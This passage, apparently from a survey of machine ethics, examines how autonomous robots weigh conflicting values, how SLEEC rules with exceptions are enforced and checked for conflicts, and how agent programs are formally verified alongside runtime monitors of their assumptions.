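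One way to avoid a common scale is to rank the concerns. Dennis describes how the aircraft agent ETHAN compares two plans by ignoring the concerns that both violate and looking at the worst remaining violation in each. It rejects the plan whose worst remaining violation is more serious or, if they are equally serious, the plan with more violations. In her example, an aircraft can turn left, which damages it and some airport hardware, turn right, which damages it and risks hitting people, or continue and risk hitting a crewed aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so the choice between them depends on the hardware and the people, and the agent turns left.

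With a ranking, designers don't have to decide how many runway lights equal one person. But a ranking gives a slight risk to people the same priority as a near-certain one, unless the designers list them as separate concerns. Under a strict ranking with safety on top, the inspection robot would follow a person around all day because of yellow cells, even if this annoyed them.

GenEth, a program that Dennis and Fisher surveyed, instead learns a principle for making trade-offs from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. The principle depends on how far apart two options are on each concern, so it can allow a small loss of safety to avoid a large loss of privacy without weighing the two at the same rate in every case. But it is harder to read than a ranking. In one fairly simple case study with a care robot, the learned principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with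 its own combination of differences between the options.

The right trade-off can also change with context. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a house that saves electricity by switching off lights. Having the lights off is worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening, when people need to see, and 0 at night. Switching off the lights therefore scores −9 in the evening and 1 at night, and no fixed value for visibility would give the right answer at both times.

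Their solution attaches a condition to each set of values. The agent starts every update from a default set, checks which conditions its current beliefs satisfy, and applies the corresponding changes. The designers must make sure that conditions that can hold at once never assign different values to the same thing. A model checker can test whether every context preserves the values that matter most to the people involved. In the inspection case, the designers could use this method to raise the safety weight during a radiation leak. They would still have to choose the weight, and the agent would have to detect the leak.

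### A governor with a character

Ramanayake and Nallur's governor for the medication robot combines four kinds of judgement without adding them together. It checks each option against its rules, estimates the option's effect on the resident's wellbeing and autonomy, and looks up the three most similar cases in a collection of expert opinions. It also uses the robot's "character", which consists of three adjustable numbers for how much the robot favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts.

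Character affects the decision only when the rules and the experts disagree. The governor accepts an option if it breaks no rule and the experts approve of it, and rejects it if it breaks a rule and the experts disapprove. If the experts approve of an option that breaks a rule, the governor accepts it only if it passes thresholds that depend on the character.

Suppose the rules require the robot to report a missed dose to the care worker, but the experts would only log it to respect the resident's autonomy. Logging has an autonomy score of 0.5. The governor requires a score of at least (10 − *C*)/10, where *C* is the robot's preference for autonomy out of 10. With a preference of 8, the threshold is 0.2 and logging passes this test. With a preference of 3, the threshold is 0.7 and logging fails. The option must also not reduce wellbeing too much or exceed the robot's risk limit.

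The researchers simulated four characters in six cases, which combined three levels of medical importance with either no missed doses or two. In every case the resident kept snoozing and acknowledging reminders without taking the medicine. When missing a dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker after the first broken promise. They did the same for blood pressure medicine after two missed doses. In these cases the experts agreed with the reporting rule, so even the robot that most favoured autonomy had no support for breaking it. The characters diverged when the medicine mattered little, as with a painkiller:

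| Character | No missed doses | Two missed doses |
|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding |
| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Logs the refusal | Logs the refusal |
| Moderate on everything | Logs the refusal | Keeps reminding |
| Favours wellbeing, accepts risk | Reports after two broken promises | Reports after one |

The moderate robot did worst in the second column. It rejected logging as too harmful to the resident's wellbeing and reporting as too great an override of her autonomy. That left only reminders, so it kept nagging her. Refusing any large loss to either value can rule out every option that would resolve the problem.

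Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 to 5. Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, for the moderate robot's nagging. But the scores are hard to interpret because the researchers had asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account. When a resident had missed two doses of blood pressure medicine, all four robots behaved identically, yet one ethicist gave them 3, 3, 4 and 5. That ethicist expected the two robots that favoured autonomy to overrule the experts. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character, rather than how well it treated the resident.

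This governor is easier to adapt than a rule book, since a care home can change three numbers or add a case to the collection. However, the expert opinions came from a single practitioner, and the three numbers cannot represent every reasonable policy. Ramanayake and Nallur point out that no character would report a refused painkiller at once but be patient about refused blood pressure medicine. A preference for wellbeing strong enough to cause an immediate report about the painkiller would also cause a quick report about the blood pressure medicine. A home might reasonably want such a policy, for instance if one resident's use of painkillers was under review.

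### Learned evidence and human choice

Some newer governors use learned models to supply the evidence. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a governor for a robot that handles objects. It combines a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with a probabilistic map of ethical risk, and overrides the robot when the risk passes a threshold. *Mechanical Conscience* also describes GRACE, an architecture that joins learned risk assessment to symbolic reasoning about obligations. GRACE separates deciding what is permitted from deciding what best achieves the goal, so that people can understand and contest the first decision. A learned model may recognise situations that no programmer wrote a rule for, but someone must still set the risk threshold.

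*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that leaves the final decision to a person. The program builds arguments that each derive a recommendation from ethical principles and facts. An argument for following the human might combine the principle of preventing harm with the fact that she is beside a red cell. This argument attacks the principle of respecting her wishes, and a second argument, which combines that principle with the fact that she is annoyed, attacks the first.

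The designers weight only the facts, not the principles. In the implemented version, an argument is as strong as its weakest fact, so one that relies on facts weighted 5 and 3 attacks with a strength of 3. The program can set attacks aside, and a solution's penalty is the strength of the strongest attack it sets aside. The user sees the possible solutions with their penalties and decides how serious a violation to accept.

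This keeps the programmers from deciding in advance that safety is worth 1.2 times as much as autonomy, but somebody must still weight things as unlike as "she is annoyed" and "the cell is red" on the same scale. The method also needs a person with time to read the solutions. A care team deciding how its robot should handle refused medicine has that time, but the inspection robot may have only one step before the human enters the cell.

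## A care robot governed by rules with exceptions

Designers can also settle a conflict between values in advance by writing exceptions into the rule. Such rules are called SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule starts with a default obligation, followed by an ordered list of "unless" clauses, each giving an exception and usually what to do instead. The order of the clauses sets the priorities, so a nurse or a lawyer can read the policy without interpreting weights like those in Cardoso and colleagues' arbiter.

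Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 with an example from a nursing home. When a user tells the robot to open the curtains, it normally opens them. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them.

Most later work has dealt with writing and checking such rules. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, enforce them while a robot runs, using a system called SLEEC@run.time. In their scenario, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre helps patients with diabetes keep to their exercise and diet plans. It reads heart rate and glucose trends from a smartwatch, counts exercise repetitions with a camera, reminds patients about meals and can call staff.

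### Writing the rules

The group followed Townsend's method. They listed principles such as dignity, privacy and autonomy, matched them to the robot's capabilities, and wrote a base rule wherever a capability affected a principle. Then they looked for cases where following the base rule would be wrong, and added an exception or another rule for each.

This produced nine rules. Most apply only within a scope, such as training time or mealtime. The researchers noted which principles each clause supports and which it compromises. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she can't eat yet, which compromises her autonomy and dignity to some extent. But if her glucose is low, the robot gives her an approved snack and informs the nurse.

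The rule for training time has three exceptions:

1. If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
2. Unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her.
3. Unless she has already been encouraged, in which case ask her on the screen how she wants to continue.
4. Unless she has physical problems from the exercises, in which case tell her that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

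### Two readings of "unless"

The English leaves open whether the last exception applies by itself or only once the other two apply. De Sanctis and colleagues take their answer from an earlier paper, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023), which translates SLEEC rules into propositional logic. Troquard and colleagues argue that "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A". "Open the curtains unless she is undressed" therefore doesn't settle what to do when she is undressed, so the rule has to add that with "in which case".

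They then nest the clauses, so that each exception modifies the one before it. Write C₀ for the condition that triggers the rule, O₀ for the default obligation, and C₁, O₁ and so on for the exceptions and their obligations. With three exceptions, the rule becomes:

- C₀ and not C₁: do O₀
- C₀ and C₁, but not C₂: do O₁
- C₀, C₁ and C₂, but not C₃: do O₂
- C₀, C₁, C₂ and C₃: do O₃

The robot reaches a later exception only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are true. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention another way to place the brackets, which makes the last exception whose condition is true take effect, whether or not the earlier conditions are true. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification language for SLEEC rules that works this second way.

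The curtain example hides the difference. Its default and its last exception both tell the robot to open the curtains, so the two readings always agree. For the exercise rule, they disagree in four cases out of eight:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | Nested reading | Last true exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Alert nurse |
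| No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask patient |
| No | Yes | Yes | Next exercise | Alert nurse |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Alert nurse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask patient | Ask patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |

SLEEC@run.time uses the nested reading. Suppose a patient finishes all her repetitions and stops because her knee hurts. The first exception is false, so the robot never checks the exception for physical problems, and a minute later it shows her the next exercise. If she had stopped early because of her knee, the robot would have encouraged her to carry on. Only one of the four cases with physical problems involves the nurse.

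De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond proportionately and distinguish a patient who lacks motivation from one who is hurt before interrupting a session. They acknowledge that severe physical problems can occur, but say the robot's main mission logic should handle them, outside the SLEEC rules.

That division of labour is defensible, but it leaves the most dangerous case to a part of the robot that the SLEEC rules don't govern. It also means engineers would have to make sure that "show the next exercise" can't displace an emergency stop, because the robot gives the enforcer's instructions precedence over tasks it had already planned.

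Switching to the other reading would not work for every rule. In the third row of the table, it makes the robot question a patient who needed encouragement earlier but has since finished her exercises. It also does badly on a rule for a firefighting drone in De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues' *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (2026). Under that rule, the drone sounds an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case the rule requires nothing. If a fire has raised the temperature above 35°C and nobody is nearby, the nested reading requires the alarm and the other reading doesn't.

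Splitting the exercise rule in two would be a safer repair. One rule would suspend the session and alert the nurse whenever a patient stops with physical problems, and the existing rule would apply only to patients without them. The mealtime rule would also benefit from being split. Its last exception alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but the robot reaches it only if she is asleep and in the REM stage of sleep. If she is awake and not ready to eat, the robot only reminds her, even if she is at risk.

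### From rules to an enforcer

The group makes the rules executable by writing them as an abstract state machine. The machine's state is a set of named values, such as "the patient is exercising: false". Its program consists of instructions of the form "if this condition holds, change these values", and it applies all the changes for a step at once. Each SLEEC rule becomes a chain of if-then-else instructions that follows the nested reading and produces a list of obligations to switch on.

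The enforcer runs this model alongside the robot in a loop:

1. **Monitor.** It collects sensor data and converts them into the conditions that the rules mention. A room at 26°C or above, for example, counts as "too warm".
2. **Analyse.** When a condition changes, it runs one step of the state machine to find out which clauses apply.
3. **Plan.** The same step returns the obligations, with any delays, deadlines or fallbacks.
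4. **Execute.** It translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot's behaviour manager, the component that schedules tasks. The behaviour manager drops what it had planned and carries them out.

This enforcer determines from the circumstances what the robot ought to do and sends the robot that instruction, whereas Arkin's governor evaluates proposed actions. The state machine runs on a separate server, so staff can upload revised rules without altering the robot's software.

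The first step depends on sharp thresholds, so a room at 25.9°C does not count as "too warm" at all. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic instead, in which a condition can be true to a degree.

De Sanctis and colleagues describe the enforcer's goal in terms of three regions. The robot is in the "ethics-respectful" region when no SLEEC rule is triggered. It is in the "ethics-critical" region when a rule is triggered and the robot can return to the ethics-respectful region by meeting the obligation. The "ethics-disregarding" region covers robots that have no rules, have incomplete rules, or fail to do what their rules require.

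These names suggest more than their definitions guarantee. A patient who is ready for lunch triggers the meal rule, so the robot counts as ethics-critical until it serves her. More seriously, the definition of "respectful" assumes that the ruleset is complete. If a patient is in distress and no rule covers her situation, the enforcer gets the same result as it would if nothing were wrong.

### Testing the enforcer

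The researchers generated 750 test cases by setting the conditions at random, and worked out the expected obligations for each from the rules. Test software on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, supplied the simulated conditions instead of sensor readings and recorded the resulting tasks instead of carrying them out. The enforcer ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. Its obligations matched the expected ones in all 750 cases.

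This is good evidence that the enforcer follows its nine rules. The tests can't show whether the rules are right or complete, because the expected answers came from the same rules. For example, a test in which an injured patient has finished her repetitions counts as a success if the robot shows her another exercise.

The rule for starting a session may contain a plainer error. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may keep the door open. The published table adds an exception that the robot does nothing if "permission was not asked". Taken literally, this means the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked. The mistake may be in the table but not in the code. But if it was also in the rules that generated the expected answers, the tests could not have exposed it.

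The evidence about the content of the rules comes from interviews with four experts. They mostly found the rules correct and suggested changes, which the researchers made between interviews. One proposed a new rule for patients who complain of being tired while they exercise. The experts disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing medical data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while another thought it simply met a legal requirement.

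All four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC methods, and the researchers recruited them by convenience sampling. They were well placed to spot a badly formed rule, but a physiotherapist or a patient might have been quicker to ask what happens to someone who finishes the exercises in pain.

The enforcer was fast, taking an average of 76.1 milliseconds (range 63 to 104) to deliver an obligation to the robot after a simulated change in conditions. The state-machine server accounted for only 1.68 milliseconds of that. To see how the server's time grows with the size of the ruleset, the researchers built 110 artificial rulesets with up to 60 rules of 20 clauses each. The time rose with roughly the square of the total number of clauses. This should rarely matter in practice, since rulesets of around 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds and the care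 robot's ruleset has only 23.

These figures cover only the time until the instruction arrives. The robot still has to reach a stable point where it can safely drop its current task, which can take much longer. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home robot that must call for help within four minutes of a person falling. Its designers had let it finish its current task first. A model checker found a run in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the person fell, took three minutes to abandon that task, and made the call after five minutes.

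De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the conditions called for it, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. The researchers present the trial as a proof of concept, and no patients in treatment took part. The prototype does not implement time limits yet, so the trial could not have tested the one-minute rest or the mealtime instruction to alert the nurse if a patient has not woken within five minutes.

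### Rules that conflict

Rules that are sensible individually can be impossible to obey together. SLEEC@run.time lets engineers declare that certain obligations, such as opening and closing the door, must never occur together. It then simulates the model with random inputs to look for violations. Other tools search for conflicts more systematically, before anyone builds an enforcer.

Calinescu and colleagues examine two rules for the same home robot. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the robot finds someone who has fallen and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must then call by minute three but may not call until minute four.

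To find such cases, a tool translates the rules into a notation for interacting processes (a process algebra) in which a clock advances in ticks. A model checker then compares the rules in pairs. It reports conflicts as well as redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. The raw output is a list of events and clock ticks, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to help people without a technical background interpret it.

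Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to respond to the alarm. But the rule then no longer stops the robot from calling against the person's wishes 61 seconds after the fall, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have kept the longer ban in every other case. The checker can confirm that a repair removes the conflict, but someone still has to notice what protection is lost.

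Because some problems involve more than two rules, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the whole ruleset into logic and have a solver search for a trace that satisfies it. They distinguish conflicts that arise every time a rule is triggered from situational conflicts, which arise only in particular circumstances. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a situational conflict that the same tool found in a health-monitoring system. A patient changes her consent while the system is tracking her vital signs outdoors. The new consent forbids the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller cannot satisfy both requirements.

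Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine projects, including care robots, a tree-disease drone and driver monitoring, with 233 rules in total. It found 62 issues. Twenty were situational conflicts, which typically depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions a system measured. The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand, which probably explains why no rule conflicted every time. Each project took less than a minute to analyse. The people who judged whether the issues were real, including an ethicist, a lawyer and engineers, also co-wrote the paper, so the study is weaker evidence of how outsiders would cope with the tool. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a later version and a preliminary study with eight stakeholders.

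These checks are harder than enforcement because they have to cover every combination of conditions. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ruleset implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. At runtime, the enforcer only has to evaluate the one combination that the sensors detect.

An engineer who uses both a checker and an enforcer needs to make sure that the two tools interpret "unless" the same way. If the checker applies the last true exception and the enforcer nests the clauses, the checker may approve a ruleset that the robot doesn't follow.

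### Rules that forbid too much or too little

A ruleset without conflicts can still interfere with the system's purpose. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, so it will leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the stakeholders want it to stay for at least 30 minutes, the rules are over-restrictive, and the tool reports which clauses are responsible.

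The opposite fault is insufficiency, where the rules permit something the stakeholders wanted to prevent. To test for it, they write down each unwanted behaviour as a "concern", and the solver looks for a trace that obeys every rule but still contains that behaviour. If they had entered "the robot shows another exercise to a patient with physical problems" as a concern, a solver using the nested reading would have returned the trace of the patient who finished her repetitions. The solver checks only the concerns on the list, so the test can't establish that the rules prevent every unwanted behaviour.

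Calinescu and colleagues found a more dangerous gap in the home robot's rule about falls. The rule's exception forbids the robot to call for help when the person does not assent, and an unconscious person cannot assent. The repair limits the exception to responsive people. The robot therefore needs a new capability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether it gets an answer.

They leave open how to tell whether a ruleset is sufficient, and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. They propose that the developers cancel the robot if the stakeholders cannot settle on a stable combination of rules and capabilities, for example because nobody can afford a reliable way to detect unconsciousness.

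## A proven decision-maker with monitored assumptions

A ruleset can pass all of these checks even if nobody has examined the program that makes the robot's other decisions. De Sanctis and colleagues, for example, left severe physical problems to the robot's main mission logic, which their SLEEC rules do not govern. If that logic is a BDI agent, engineers can search the program for bad decisions before the robot runs. The search relies on assumptions about the world, and a monitor can check those assumptions while the robot works.

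### Searching the agent's program

Many model checkers search an engineer's simplified model of a program. Webster, Fisher and colleagues first checked such a model of a basic controller for an uncrewed aircraft against a selection of the Rules of the Air that pilots follow. They then wrote a more advanced controller in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents, and checked it with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). AJPF searches the runs of the agent program itself, so nobody has to show that a model matches the program.

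AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a checker for Java programs. It can run Gwendolen agents because their interpreter is written in Java. The search works roughly like this:

1. AJPF starts the agent with its initial beliefs and goals.
2. Whenever the agent asks its sensors for input, AJPF supplies one possible set of observations and saves the state of the program, so that it can come back and try the others.
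3. It lets the agent update its beliefs, choose a plan and take the next step, and compares the result with the property that the engineers want to prove.
4. When it reaches a state that it has already explored, it returns to the last saved state with untried observations.

AJPF proves the property if it checks every possible run and finds none that breaks it. If it finds one that does, it shows that run to the engineers.

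Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) use a car's cruise control as an example in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*. Its sensors can report four things: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. With no assumptions about the road or the driver, AJPF has to try all 16 combinations every time the agent requests input.

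### Properties about beliefs and intentions

AJPF's property language adds operators for an agent's stored reasons to temporal logic. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, list them:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | Agent a believes f |
| G(a, f) | Agent a has the goal of making f true |
| I(a, f) | Agent a intends f |
| ID(a, x) | Agent a intends to take action x |
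| A(a, x) | Agent a takes action x |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment |

The language writes "always" as □ and "eventually" as ◇, so G here stands for a goal. An engineer could require that whenever an inspection rover believes there is danger, it eventually intends to avoid it:

□(B(rover, danger) → ◇I(rover, avoid))

Suppose the rover's only plan for danger is to adopt the intention "avoid" when it gains the belief "danger" while not taking a radiation reading. To refute the property, AJPF must find a run in which the rover believes there is danger and never afterwards intends to avoid it. Such a run is infinite, but a program with finitely many states must eventually repeat a state, so AJPF only has to find a loop.

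This program has a loop. If the sensors report danger while the rover is taking a reading, the plan does not apply because the rover is busy. When the reading ends, the rover still believes there is danger, but only gaining that belief triggers the plan, so the rover starts another reading and the loop repeats. The programmer can remove the loop by letting the plan apply during readings.

This property has the same form as "every request eventually gets an answer", which no monitor can decide. AJPF can decide it because it searches the whole program, while a monitor checks only the events so far.

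### What the proof leaves out

As with Bremner and colleagues' decision module, the proof shows that the rover chooses correctly given its beliefs, not that the beliefs are true or that its actions succeed. The word "eventually" also sets no deadline.

An engineer can replace I(rover, avoid) with A(rover, retreat), a stronger requirement that the program issue the command to retreat. Even then, the wheels might jam, so to prove that the danger ends, the engineer would have to assume that retreating works.

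Some properties that seem to describe actions only describe beliefs. The main property that Ferrando and colleagues proved for their cruise control is:

□(B(car, safe) → □◇(B(car, safe) ∨ B(car, braking)))

The property means that once the car has believed that it is safe to accelerate, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. But the program adds the belief "braking" just before it sends the command to brake, without waiting for evidence that the car is slowing down, so the property would hold even in a car with no brakes.

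The formula starts with a condition because the program brakes when the belief "safe" disappears. A car that starts up in an unsafe position has no such belief that could disappear, so the property does not cover it.

### Choosing the least bad plan

The same kind of proof can cover a choice between bad options. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues report verifying that an agent with a ranked ethical policy chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. The team's earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, shows how this works in ETHAN, the aircraft agent that compares plans by their worst violations.

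ETHAN uses its ethical ranking only as a fallback. Its ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and the researchers assume these plans are ethical. If no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried them all without success, it requests new ones from a planner. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns it might violate.

In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules tell ETHAN's aircraft to turn right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans, where a higher rank means a more serious violation:

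| Plan | Concerns it might violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Avoiding other aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | The 500-foot rule (2), avoiding objects on the ground (3), avoiding other aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base, because an emergency landing carries the same risk of hitting an aircraft, plus two other risks.

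For the proof, the researchers let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. They checked one property for each of the four concerns. Each property requires that if the chosen plan violates that concern, every untried plan violates it too or violates another concern at least as serious. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property.

These four properties are weaker than the claim that the agent always picks the best plan. If the agent made an emergency landing after the failed left turn, without trying to return to base, all four would still hold, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft, which is on all four lists. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

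The researchers call the verification preliminary and do not know how it scales. They also had to add beliefs and rules to the agent solely for the proof, which they consider undesirable because these could change how the program runs.

The proof also depends on the planner's labels. In these experiments, the researchers wrote the plans and labels themselves. In another scenario, the agent is low on fuel and lands on an empty public road instead of a field with people in it. If the planner had labelled the crowded field as empty, a correct agent might still have landed there.

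The proof also does not show that the ranking is right. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that eliciting values from stakeholders is not enough to guarantee that an ethical system is correct.

### Assuming something about the world

The number of combinations that AJPF has to try doubles with each new thing the sensors can report. Engineers can reduce this number by ruling out combinations they think will never occur. Bremner and colleagues, for example, excluded combinations in which the comparisons of distance were circular, such as A being closer than B, B closer than C, and C closer than A.

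That assumption is safe because it follows from arithmetic, but assumptions about drivers and machinery can be false. If a cruise control crashes whenever someone presses both pedals, and the engineers assume that nobody ever does, the proof will succeed but the car may still crash. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed writing the assumptions once and using them in both the proof and a monitor.

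In the 2018 version, engineers had to write the assumptions directly as trace expressions, which people found hard to use. The 2021 version adds a simpler language with three kinds of constraint:

- **When:** the agent believes one thing only while it believes another. For example, the driver accelerates only while it is safe.
- **Before:** the agent must observe one thing, or take an action, before it observes another. For example, the rover's wheels are ready before it completes a movement.
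- **Cause:** an action always produces a particular belief. For example, the command to open the mast makes the rover believe that the mast is open.

A compiler turns these constraints into a trace expression, from which a second program generates the simulated environment that AJPF searches. Once the proof succeeds, the engineers connect the agent to its real sensors and motors, and a monitor checks the incoming beliefs and outgoing actions against the same trace expression.

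For the first constraint above, the monitor needs three states:

| State | "Safe" appears | "Safe" disappears | Driver starts accelerating | Driver stops accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Mismatch | Unsafe |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Accelerating | Safe |
| Accelerating | Accelerating | Mismatch | Accelerating | Safe |

The top row shows the obvious mismatch, in which a driver accelerates into danger. The bottom row shows how strong the assumption is. If a lorry pulls out in front of a driver who is already accelerating, "safe" becomes false before the driver can release the accelerator, and the monitor reports a mismatch. This situation is not rare on a motorway, but the proof with this assumption does not cover it.

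A mismatch means that the run has left the set of runs that AJPF searched, so the proof no longer applies, but the agent has not necessarily done anything wrong. The lack of a mismatch is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The cruise control's property is that something will eventually happen, which is guaranteed only if the assumptions hold until then. Finding no mismatch so far does not guarantee that they will.

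Ferrando and colleagues have not yet proved that the generated environment behaves exactly as the trace expression specifies. They did find that, without constraints, it gave the same number of states as an environment they had written by hand.

### The cruise control

Both versions of the work test the method on a cruise control connected to a motorway simulator, but with different assumptions. The 2021 version adds a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover.

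| Study | Assumptions | Search without them | Search with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and has accelerated before the car reaches the speed limit | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
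| Curiosity, 2021 | Nine constraints on the wheels, mast and arm | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

In the 2021 cruise control, the first assumption reduces the 16 combinations of observations to 12, and the second reduces them to 6 until the driver first accelerates.

The second assumption looks wrong, however. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a car must have accelerated to reach the speed limit, but the constraint requires the *driver* to have accelerated. The agent is supposed to bring the car up to the limit itself, and it does so only when the driver is not accelerating. On an ordinary trip, the car could therefore reach the limit before the driver had touched the accelerator, and the monitor would report a mismatch. A "before" constraint on the agent's "accelerate" action would be closer to what they describe.

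For this program, a false assumption does little damage, because AJPF also proved the property without any assumptions. That proof took less than eight minutes longer and does not depend on how people drive.

A second version of the program does need assumptions. The original agent overrides the driver: it lets the car accelerate only when it is safe, and it brakes in unsafe conditions even if the driver is accelerating. Many people think that an autonomous car should not do this, so the second version removes these restrictions. The property is then false in general, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. It is true under the assumption that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe.

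The researchers then deliberately broke the assumption by accelerating in unsafe conditions in the simulator, and caused a crash. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, but it had no way to stop the car.

### The Mars rover

In the second study, a simulated Curiosity rover patrols four waypoints and raises or lowers its mast and arm along the way. The simulation uses official data and 3D models of the rover and the Martian terrain. The sensors can report eight things, which gives 256 combinations at each step, and AJPF ran out of memory when run without assumptions.

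Three of the nine constraints require the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before the rover completes a movement. Two require that neither the mast nor the arm is both open and closed. The other four require that the commands to open and close the mast and arm always work.

With these constraints, AJPF proved that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first waypoint with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling the second with its mast closed and its arm open. The four constraints on commands assume that the mechanical failures most likely to prevent this do not occur, so the proof mainly shows that the program issues its commands in the right order.

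To test the monitor, the researchers made the mast fail to open. After the rover commanded the mast to open, the monitor's trace expression allowed no further action until the rover believed the mast was open. The rover instead commanded its wheels to turn, and the monitor reported that command as the mismatch.

The monitor therefore detected the failure one command late. The constraint has no deadline, so if the rover had sent no more commands, the monitor would have waited indefinitely. A slow mast could also cause a false alarm by opening just after the next command. The agent never detected the problem, because its program doesn't check that the mast has opened before it drives on. Gwendolen has an instruction that makes an agent wait for a belief, but a rover that used it would have stood still for as long as the mast was stuck.

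The monitor took an average of 0.5 milliseconds to process an event in the cruise control study and 0.68 milliseconds in the Curiosity study. Neither its speed nor its memory use got worse over traces of about 500 events. The researchers ran these tests on an ordinary PC with 16 gigabytes of memory, so the figures could be quite different on a rover's computer.

These two studies show that one set of assumptions can be the basis for both a proof and a monitor. They don't show how often real drivers or rovers would violate the assumptions, since both systems were simulated and the researchers caused both violations themselves.

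### After a mismatch

A mismatch found during testing is useful because the engineers can correct the assumption, rerun the proof and test again until the mismatches stop. If a mismatch occurs in service, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a fail-safe system, or having the agent reason about whether it is still safe. They did not build any of these responses.

The right response depends on the machine. A rover can usually stop and wait for instructions from Earth. A car that is accelerating towards an obstacle has perhaps a second or two, and handing control to the driver will not help, because the driver's foot caused the mismatch. An automatic response would have to override the driver, and the researchers changed the program to avoid that.

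Stopping at every mismatch would also be excessive. Ferrando and colleagues point out that pressing both pedals at once violates an assumption but may do no harm, and they leave distinguishing dangerous mismatches from acceptable ones to future work. Engineers could do part of this in advance by repeating the proof with one assumption removed each time. If the property still holds, a mismatch with that assumption alone does not affect it. This would be practical for the cruise control, but a search for Curiosity might run out of memory again.

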